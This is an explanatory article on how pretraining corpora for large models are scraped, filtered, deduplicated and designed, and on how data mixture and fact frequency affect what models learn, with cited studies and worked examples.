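# Scraped, curated and designed pretraining data: how the make-up of a corpus shapes what large models learn and generalise

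## What a pretraining corpus is and how one can be scraped, curated or designed

A pretraining corpus is the body of data on which a large model does the first and largest part of its training. A language model's corpus is text, such as web pages, books, program code, scientific papers, court opinions and chat logs. An image model's corpus is pictures, usually with captions. Most of this material comes from the public web, and most of it is included because someone could download it. Developers can also remove bad pages, change how much of the text comes from each source, or collect and generate material according to a plan. Research on how these choices affect the finished model has grown quickly since 2019, although the makers of leading models seldom publish how they build their corpora.

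### Tokens, prediction and loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. OpenAI estimates that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The model then takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

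Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over the text. With logarithms to base 2, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, one given a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits, and one given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) in the direction that lowers the loss.

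This exercise teaches more than word order because of what the text contains. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues list passages from their web data in which an English writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. Some knowledge of French lowers the loss on such passages. They conjectured that a large enough model would learn translation, summarising and question answering in this way, without anyone labelling the examples. If that is right, the corpus determines which tasks the model practises, whether or not anyone chose them.

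### How much text a model needs

One full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. Pretraining usually lasts one epoch or a few. The compute a run needs depends on the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. Researchers count it in FLOPs (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and estimate it as 6ND. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens therefore needs about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

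With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to find the best balance between model size and amount of text. They found that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, which is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They then tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on nearly every task.

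The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a guide, and developers often ignore it on purpose. A small model takes little compute to run once it is trained, so training it for much longer can be worthwhile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The best ratio also doesn't seem to be constant. *Skaling* (2026) finds that it falls as compute grows. It seems to depend on the quality of the text too, so better text can, within limits, make up for having less of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, cites a finding that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

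### Why the make-up of the corpus matters

Suppose the corpus consists of k domains, such as code, encyclopedia articles and news. Call the share of training tokens from domain i h<sub>i</sub>, and the model's average loss on that domain L<sub>i</sub>(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. In the set-up of Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, the quantity that training tries to minimise comes to

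$$L_h(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i \, L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = 1.$$

Each source's share of the corpus determines how much an improvement on that source lowers the total loss. Imagine a corpus with 90% general web pages and 10% case law, and a model with room for just one more improvement. It could lower its loss on web pages by 0.02 or its loss on case law by 0.10. The first option lowers the total loss by 0.018 and the second by 0.010, so training favours the web pages. If case law rises to 20% of the corpus and the legal texts are otherwise the same, the two options lower the total by 0.016 and 0.020, so training favours case law.

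A model with unlimited capacity could make both improvements, so the competition is strongest in small models. Dai and Zheng (2026) build a theory on this in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They assume that domains share a core of frequent skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and differ in a long tail of rare, specialised ones. In their account, every model learns the core and the tails compete for the remaining capacity, so the loss on one domain depends on the shares of all the others. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) models pretraining in much the same way.

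The effect can be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model could complete. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Above 30%, recall began to climb. Invented biographies are an extreme case because nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them, but the team saw a similar jump when it used exercises on the slope of a line instead.

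In Dai and Zheng's theory, the best training mixture gives extra weight to domains that are hard to learn, because they need more examples. If capacity were the only limit, the best training shares would match what one wants the model to be good at.

### Scraping, curation and design

There are three broad ways to decide what goes into a corpus. Scraping takes whatever data is available on the web, with little choice of content. Curation selects, cleans, removes or reweights existing data. Design first specifies how the data should vary, then collects or generates data to cover that range.

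Someone who wants to train a small model on cooking recipes might scrape every web page containing the word "recipe" and collect a million pages (the numbers here are made up). Banana bread recipes appear eleven thousand times, often word for word, because recipe sites copy one another. Much of the text is cookie notices and readers' comments. The cuisines appear in proportion to how much their cooks post online, which has little to do with how many people cook that way.

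Curation starts from the same million pages. Our compiler drops the copies, strips out the notices, discards any page without a list of ingredients and is left with 200,000 recipes. Few are Ethiopian, so the compiler repeats each of those three times to raise their share. Curation cannot supply a recipe that nobody posted, so if the web has no low-salt Ethiopian stew for a pressure cooker, the curated corpus won't have one either.

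To design the corpus, the compiler first lists the ways recipes should differ, known as factors of variation: 20 cuisines, 30 main ingredients, 10 cooking methods and 5 diets. That makes 30,000 combinations, and the compiler removes those that make no sense, such as a vegan beef roast. Cooks, a program or another language model then produce recipes for the remaining combinations, or for a well-spread sample of them. The method's weak point is that the list may be missing a factor. If it leaves out altitude, for example, all the recipes will be written for sea level without stating it.

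The biographies that Gu and colleagues invented are an example of designed data. Each fictional person has a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A program draws each value at random, independently of the others, from a predefined list and writes it out using one of five sentence templates. The researchers therefore knew which facts the data contained and how often each appeared.

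Corpora usually combine the three approaches, and papers use the terms inconsistently. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) uses "curated" only for hand-picked sources such as books and technical papers, which it contrasts with filtered web text. Filtering the web is also curation in the wider sense given above.

### Quality, quantity, variety and coverage

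The recipes also help to separate properties that people often group together as "good data". Quantity is the number of tokens, and the raw scrape has by far the most. Quality is a property of each document, such as whether a recipe is complete, correct and free of stray menu text. Variety is how much the documents differ from one another. A corpus of 200,000 flawless banana bread recipes would have quantity and quality but almost no variety.

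Coverage is how much of a chosen space the data reaches, measured here by how many of those 30,000 combinations have at least one recipe. A varied corpus can still have gaps. It might include many Thai dishes and many steamed dishes but no steamed Thai dishes, so that every value is present but a combination is missing.

Quality is the hardest of the four to define. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that human judgements of quality were of limited use for selecting good training text. Researchers mostly judge quality by training a model on the data and testing it, so what counts as quality depends on the tests they choose. Filtering for quality also reduces quantity, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) warn in *The FineWeb Datasets* that too much filtering can leave too little text to train a general model.

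Even a very large corpus can contain little text on some subjects. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran classifiers over more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages started in 2007. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects, and conversation was scarce. A developer can raise the share of a scarce subject, but Parmar and colleagues point out that this reduces the shares of other sources and may weaken the model in the areas they cover.

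### History: from WebText to DCLM, 2019–2024

Before GPT-2, most language models trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as many kinds as possible. They scraped the pages behind outbound links on the forum Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma, the points a post gets from users' votes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes the votes as a rough sign that other people had found a page interesting. The team did not use Common Crawl, the obvious source, because they found too much of it unintelligible. They also chose not to select pages that resembled a particular test, because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform. After cleaning, WebText, the resulting corpus, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

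Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, chose their data more deliberately. Their corpus of 825 gibibytes combined 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, court opinions, code, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. Filtered Common Crawl supplied only 18% of it. The team set the shares by hand and gave extra weight to sources it thought better. English Wikipedia, for example, appeared three times in each epoch, though it still made up only 1.5% of the corpus. The team chose some sources to fill known gaps, adding a set of mathematical problems because language models were poor at mathematics. In its tests, models trained on the Pile did better on all 22 components than models trained on Common Crawl text, partly, as one would expect, because they had trained on the same kinds of text as the test.

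The RefinedWeb study provided evidence that a model could do well without hand-picked sources of this sort, which many developers by 2023 believed a strong model needed. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues used only Common Crawl, deliberately left out Wikipedia and other favourite sources, and removed nearly 90% of the documents by filtering and deduplication. They then trained identical models on different corpora and compared average accuracy on six tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2% and the one trained on the Pile scored 53.4%. At 3 billion, the scores were 59.8% and 57.9%.

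Before filtering, the same web text scored 52.7% at 1 billion parameters, below the Pile, so this result was not a victory for raw web data, although people sometimes cite it as one. When the team applied its filtering and deduplication to the Pile, the Pile's score rose to 55.2%, which closed most of the gap. The Pile's disadvantage therefore came more from repeated and messy text than from the choice of sources.

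Two large projects in 2024 made such comparisons routine. For FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained more than 70 small models that differed only in their data, and kept the processing steps that helped. They also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational. Models trained on it did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), by Li and colleagues, is a contest to build the best training dataset. The organisers extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl. Entrants filter a random sample of it, which holds 15.7 trillion tokens at the largest of the contest's five scales, or mix data from sources of their own. Everyone at a given scale uses the same training recipe, so only the dataset differs. A model with 7 billion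 parameters trained on the organisers' own entry scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute.

### More data or better-chosen data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much better data and better models each contributed to pretraining progress from 2019 to 2025. They trained each year's public model recipe on each year's public corpus and compared the results on ten benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models to a 3.7-fold increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on some 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in their 2019 corpus. The data gain at this scale therefore probably came much more from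 better selection than from larger corpora.

Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large one may have enough to take in nearly everything and still learn the useful part. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens must repeat what is left many times, which can do more harm than a lower average quality. They did not test this at scale. It therefore remains an open question when choosing the data helps more than having more of it, for a given model, budget and supply of text.

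## How a web crawl is turned into a training set

Between 6 and 19 November 2026, Common Crawl fetched 2.20 billion web pages from 41.2 million hosts. The pages take up 382 tebibytes uncompressed (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), or about 190 kilobytes each. A thousand words of English need only about six kilobytes, so most of what a crawler collects is layout code, scripts and menus.

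Before training, developers extract the text from crawled web pages, identify its language, filter it with simple rules, remove duplicates, score its quality, delete benchmark answers and sort what remains. The order of these steps varies.

### From web page to plain text

A program called an extractor reads the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it, and selects the parts that are probably the main content. For the blog post, it should keep the recipe and drop the cookie notice. Mistakes are hard to repair because the later steps usually work only on the extracted text. If the extractor mistakes the table of ingredients for a navigation menu and removes it, the model gets a recipe without ingredients. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of extractor changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on WikiTQ, a test of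 questions about tables, and by up to 3 points on HumanEval, a test of writing code. They also got more usable text by running several extractors in parallel.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used a separate extraction process for pages with code or mathematics. Meta also removed Markdown symbols, such as the asterisks and hash signs that mark bold type and headings, because they harmed the performance of a model trained mainly on web text.

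The next program identifies each page's language. Many teams use fastText, a simple classifier that averages numerical representations of a text's words and is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Meta used it to sort documents into 176 languages. The pipeline in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models that run on users' own devices, keeps a page only if fastText gives English a score of at least 0.65.

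Simple rules then remove obvious rubbish. *MobileLLM-R2* sets a minimum of 50 words and a maximum of 100,000. Other rules delete page numbers or licence statements. These rules take little compute and are easy to understand, but they rely on stand-ins for quality such as line length, so they can wrongly remove a list of ingredients because its lines are short. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) warns that rules for whole documents can discard a lot of good text, and uses a language model to judge each line instead. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) switched off the simple rules for pages that a classifier had rated highly, which gave them more usable text without reducing accuracy.

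Filtering rules can also let too much through. A Mozilla Foundation (2024) study criticised popular filtered versions of Common Crawl because their makers often removed little more than pornography and menu text, and left in many other kinds of problematic content.

### Removing copies and benchmark answers

The later steps are easiest to follow in Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its code. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the project's data pipeline. Marin starts from 152 open datasets rather than raw pages, and other groups have already extracted and filtered many of them. Together the datasets contain 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. A handful of organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia and Hugging Face, supply most of the tokens. Their datasets draw on the same public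 archives, so our banana bread page may appear several times.

Repeated text makes models worse and more likely to memorise passages. Datakit looks for copies across all the datasets together. It removed 2.33 billion documents (about 12%) containing 2.13 trillion tokens (about 8%). In *MobileLLM-R2* the same step removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlaps between datasets made from Common Crawl. A raw crawl would probably lose much more, since the makers of these datasets had already removed many copies.

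Exact copies are easy to find, but recipe sites often change a few words when they copy a page. Many developers find these near-copies with a method called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so MinHash converts every run into a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity.

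Repeating this with many different conversions gives each document a short list of numbers. The developer splits the list into groups and treats two documents as likely copies if they agree on every number in at least one group. With 14 groups of 8 numbers, two documents with similarity s match with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and almost 99% at 0.85.

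Datakit also deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark, because test questions circulate online and a model that has trained on them can score well from memory. Held warns that even the part of a dataset labelled as training data may contain an existing benchmark's test questions. This step removed another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion. A similar rule in *MobileLLM-R2* removed 0.4% of the tokens, compared with roughly 0.05% at Marin. Exact matching misses reworded or translated questions.

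Every remaining document gets a topic label and a quality label. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists, sorts the documents into 40 topics. A quality classifier then places each document in one of five bands, with separate thresholds for types of content such as code, prose and mathematics. The 40 topics and five bands make 200 buckets. Marin does not automatically discard the lower bands, because much of the text a model is given in use is messy too. The team used just over 1,000 small training runs to help decide how often to draw from each bucket.

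### What a quality classifier learns

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard way to train a quality classifier. A developer picks a small reference set of text that seems good, such as answers to questions, and takes equal numbers of documents from it and from the crawl. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 in this study), and the classifier learns to tell from these which set the document came from. It then scores every document in the crawl between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the top fraction.

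If the classifier does this as well as possible, the score of a document x is

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where the two p's are how probable the document is in the reference set and in the crawl. A high score therefore requires a document to be much more common in the reference set than in the crawl. Suppose that news summaries make up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the crawl, while explanations of chemistry make up 0.1% and 0.01%. The summaries score 0.33 and the chemistry scores 0.91, although the reference set contains twenty times as many summaries.

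The team trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected in this way, using several reference sets. As they kept a smaller top fraction of the text, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose. If the gain came from the text's resemblance to the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. With most sets, their loss on it fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the models worse at predicting the reference text than no filtering. Accuracy and loss improved together only with a reference set built from ARC-Easy itself.

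To find out why, the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest, which looked most like ordinary web text. So the classifier had in effect filtered the reference set as well, and the text it scored highest there was closer to the test questions. This also explains how training on the filtered crawl could beat training on the reference set directly, even when that set was large enough. Most of these results rest on one easy test and small models, but they make it doubtful that collecting more reference text is always the best use of effort.

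Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of quality, under which a model trained on cleaner text should do better, even on messy text, than a model trained on the messy text. This held when they built mixtures of clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not when they compared the classifier's high-scoring and low-scoring documents, which suggests that the scores largely reflect style and subject. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which scores pages with ten classifiers, defines quality only as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a proxy for benchmark results.

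Such a score can have unwanted effects. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of what filters do to web text, cites evidence that quality filters can disfavour writing by minority groups. Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters increase benchmark contamination. A likely reason is that test questions resemble the tidy, educational text that these filters rate highly.

### What a crawl has too much and too little of

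A filter that responds to style and subject changes the mix of both in the corpus. Measuring that change requires labels for both, which crawled pages don't have. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a system that gives each page one of 24 topics, such as Health or History, and one of 24 formats, such as Academic Writing or Q&A Forums. A banana bread recipe, for example, has the format Tutorials.

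The researchers drafted the categories from existing web directories and revised them after seeing how a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, applied them to sample pages. Running that model on a whole crawl would take too much compute, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce its labels. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one, and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

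A page's topic and format turned out to be nearly independent. Automatically grouping the pages by their embeddings produced groups that followed topic much more closely than format. Marin's 40 topics also come from embeddings, so they may miss differences in format too.

The team then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens chosen by different methods. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation.

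| How Wettig and colleagues chose the text | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Average of nine tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Adjusted shares of topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier with adjusted shares | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM classifier with adjusted shares | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

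Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates pages for educational value, raised models' MMLU scores and lowered their HellaSwag scores. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the overall gain came from the change in the mix of topics and formats. They matched the topic and format shares of the pages the classifier selected, without using its scores to choose individual pages, and kept up to 84% of the gain. The same method kept considerably less of the gain from the DCLM classifier, so that classifier must also distinguish between pages with the same topic and format.

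The right mix of topics and formats depends on the purpose. The team estimates that to do well on MMLU, a model needs far more Science & Technology than the crawl contains, and more History, Health, Academic Writing and Q&A Forums. For HellaSwag, it needs many more Tutorials and more pages on Home & Hobbies and Fashion & Beauty. Some subjects are too scarce to have their own category. WebOrganizer puts mathematics under Science & Technology and combines manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities in one Industrial topic. By contrast, most of the documents that Parmar and colleagues classified were homepages, news or blogs.

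Topic and format do not fully describe a corpus either. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) labelled about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, for features of storytelling such as conflict, sensory detail and cause and effect. These features were unevenly spread over sources, topics and formats, so a developer who cuts the share of one source may remove much of the storytelling without noticing.

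According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, standard quality filters also discard the little-visited pages where rare facts are concentrated. The model's developers went back to such pages, linked related documents and cross-checked conflicting facts, which produced 220,000 records and 3 billion tokens.

### Selection by written instructions

A developer can also describe good training text in words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a strong language model with a handwritten prompt to judge whether to keep a page, and trains less compute-intensive classifiers to predict its decisions. Classifiers that are all meant to measure quality can disagree widely. Given one page the judge would keep and one it would discard, the best of four classifiers listed in the report ranked the first page higher 95% of the time and the worst did so 60% of the time, when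 guessing would give 50%.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) extends this approach to text extraction. Its method, GC-LLM, gives a language model the raw HTML of a page and a written specification of useful training data. The model either rewrites the page as training text or discards it, so a single step replaces the extractor, the rules and the quality classifier. In principle, a developer who wants to keep lists of ingredients can ask for them in the specification.

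From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, the corpus by Su and colleagues. Liang compared models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters by their bits per byte, which is the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. This measure allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. On two sets of tests, the models trained on GC-LLM's text had up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than those trained on either rival corpus. DCLM's strict filter had evidently discarded a lot of usable text.

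Running a large language model on every page of a crawl takes a lot of compute. Liang therefore trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two neural networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. In a cascade, smaller models typically handle the easy cases so that larger ones have less to process. This cascade matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions to keep or discard a page. Surprisingly, it also lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. This may be because a method that needs less compute can search much more of the crawl, which leaves more fresh text to train on. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

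### Permission to use the pages

Website owners can keep their pages out of future crawls, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers that may not visit the site. A crawler's operator can ignore this file. Some owners block crawlers outright, and Common Crawl keeps a public ledger of opt-outs. The pages in a crawl therefore depend partly on which owners object.

Nobody can reproduce Marin's training data exactly, because one of its sources keeps changing. That source is a collection of code whose maintainers regularly delete the work of people who opt out. Held's team downloads it from the maintainers each time and does not keep a public copy of its own, so that these deletions carry through to Marin.

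Researchers have also built corpora from material that anyone may use, out of concern about using text without permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It adapts DCLM's quality classifier for the web pages but sets an extremely low threshold, so that only noisy text is removed. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on this corpus were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar compute. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents about two trillion tokens of text that is free of copyright or openly licensed. That is enough to train a small or medium-sized model, but far less than the 15 to 40 trillion tokens used to train recent open-weight models, by Held's count.

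### How much compute better corpora have saved

Patel and Han credited better corpora with a 12-fold reduction in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for better models, which gives a rough idea of how much this work helps. They could not compare their models by loss because each had trained on different text, so they used OLMES, a set of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points to get steadier estimates.

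Because they trained each model recipe on each corpus, they could also check whether the newer corpora helped only newer models. The benefit was mostly not limited to newer models. Adding one effect for the corpus to one for the recipe, with no interaction between them, explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Part of the gain from data may come from a closer fit to this kind of test. UltraFineWeb, one of the 2025 corpora that Patel and Han cite, used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's results, and Nait Saada and colleagues got their best ARC-Easy scores when they used the test itself as the reference set. The comparison also undervalues work on models. Patel and Han point out that much of this work made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These problems rarely arise in runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

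The saving may also be hard to repeat. Curation can improve a fixed stock of text only so much, and Patel and Han did not test whether adding synthetic data to it makes models worse.

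## How often a fact or concept must appear before a model learns it

Every filter changes how often facts and concepts appear in a corpus. To study the effect of these frequencies, some researchers count how often a fact or concept appears in an existing corpus and compare the count with a trained model's accuracy. Others invent facts and insert them into the training data a known number of times.

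### Concept counts in image data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted concepts in the pretraining data of models that link images and text. One such model, CLIP, trains on captioned images and can then choose from a list the class name that best fits a photograph. This is called "zero-shot" classification because CLIP isn't trained on labelled examples of those classes. The team wanted to know how often the classes had appeared in the pretraining data.

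"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five datasets of image-caption pairs, the largest of which holds about 400 million pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. The second check mattered because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and picture shared no listed concept.

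Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For classification, this means

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where f is the number of pretraining pairs that show the concept and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase.

Suppose b, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in pictures, is 8 points (an invented figure). Suppose also that a CLIP model has seen 100 pictures of wormsnakes and recognises 40% of them, and has seen a million pictures of dogs and recognises 72%. Raising its accuracy on wormsnakes by 8 points takes 900 more pictures. The next three gains of 8 points take 9,000, 90,000 and 900,000 more. The model therefore needs a million wormsnake pictures in total to recognise wormsnakes as well as it recognises dogs.

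Scraping ten times as much of the web would multiply both counts by ten and add 8 points to the accuracy on each animal, so the gap would stay at 32 points until accuracy on dogs approached its ceiling. Adding just 900 pictures of wormsnakes could produce the same 8-point gain on them. If the rule holds, improving a rare concept takes far less data with targeted collection than with a larger scrape.

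Over two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in all four datasets used for the CLIP models, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had collected and cleaned them differently.

Count and accuracy might correlate only because common concepts have more pretraining pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, the team tested models trained on a 200-million-pair dataset without the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests. Accuracy fell, but the straight-line relationship remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures and captions with a different spread of concepts. Neither check varied the count of one concept while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence that frequency causes the differences in accuracy is stronger for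 the inserted facts described below.

The team also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, so the count needed for a given accuracy is not fixed. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that how often single objects appear in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP handles unseen combinations of them. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also follows how often two concepts appear together.

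### How many facts a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies, like those that Gu and colleagues later used, to measure how many bits of knowledge a model stores. A birth city drawn at random from 200 equally likely cities contains log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits, of information. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so it has stored 6.6 bits. A whole biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

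Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter when each biography appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold some 4 million biographies at 1,000 appearances each, or 2 million at 100, ignoring the names. The 2-bit figure hardly changed with the model's shape or the kind of facts. *It's All Training* (2026) compares that figure with a later estimate of 3.6 bits, which came from training models on random strings of bits.

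Appearances in these experiments differ from epochs because the program could word each sentence in 50 ways and put the sentences in any order. A model might therefore train on 1,000 descriptions of a person without seeing the same paragraph twice. Repeating one fixed paragraph 1,000 times gave a slightly lower capacity, because the model also used some of it to memorise sentence structure.

The wording made much more difference to whether a model could use what it had stored. In the usual test, researchers train a model on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and ask it about the other half. In an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), accuracy was 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences, and 9.7% when each had a single fixed text. The number of times a fact appears is therefore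 a poor guide to whether a model can use it, unless one also knows how varied those appearances were. This is one reason developers have language models rewrite training text.

### What junk text does to capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The junk described 100 million other invented people, so many that a typical one appeared less than once in the whole run. The table compares the amount of useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 appearances and no junk.

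| Junk making up seven eighths of the tokens | Appearances of each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 appearances without junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | the same |
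| 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | the same |

The table shows that the loss depends heavily on the conditions. More training recovered most of the twentyfold loss, although the model still learned less from 1,000 appearances with junk than from 100 without it. Repetitive junk did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned the facts about the 1,000 people and had nothing more to learn from them. The twentyfold loss is still the figure people usually cite. *It's All Training*, for instance, gives it as a reason for replacing web text with a corpus generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

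The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a web address such as wikipedia.org before each document would have the same effect, since the model could learn on its own which sites are rich in facts.

The junk in this experiment was unusually bad because it had the same form as the useful text and contained nothing that could help a model predict that text, whereas even a poor web page contains grammar and common words. The twentyfold figure is therefore better read as an extreme case than as an estimate of the effect of unfiltered web text. Larger models trained with more compute may also be less affected by junk.

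### Why learning can start abruptly

Gu and colleagues saw recall jump as they raised the share of biographies, and it also jumped as they enlarged the model. With the share fixed, recall stayed near zero until the model passed a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60%. When the share was smaller, the model had to be larger before recall rose.

The proposed explanation is that individual facts compete for the model's limited capacity, which training fills with whatever lowers the total loss most. If a fact appears once in every 100 million tokens, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by one hundred-millionth of a bit per token. If using the same capacity to predict ordinary web text better would lower the average loss by twice as much, the model will not learn the fact. All the biographies in the main experiments were equally frequent, so they crossed the threshold for being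 learned together.

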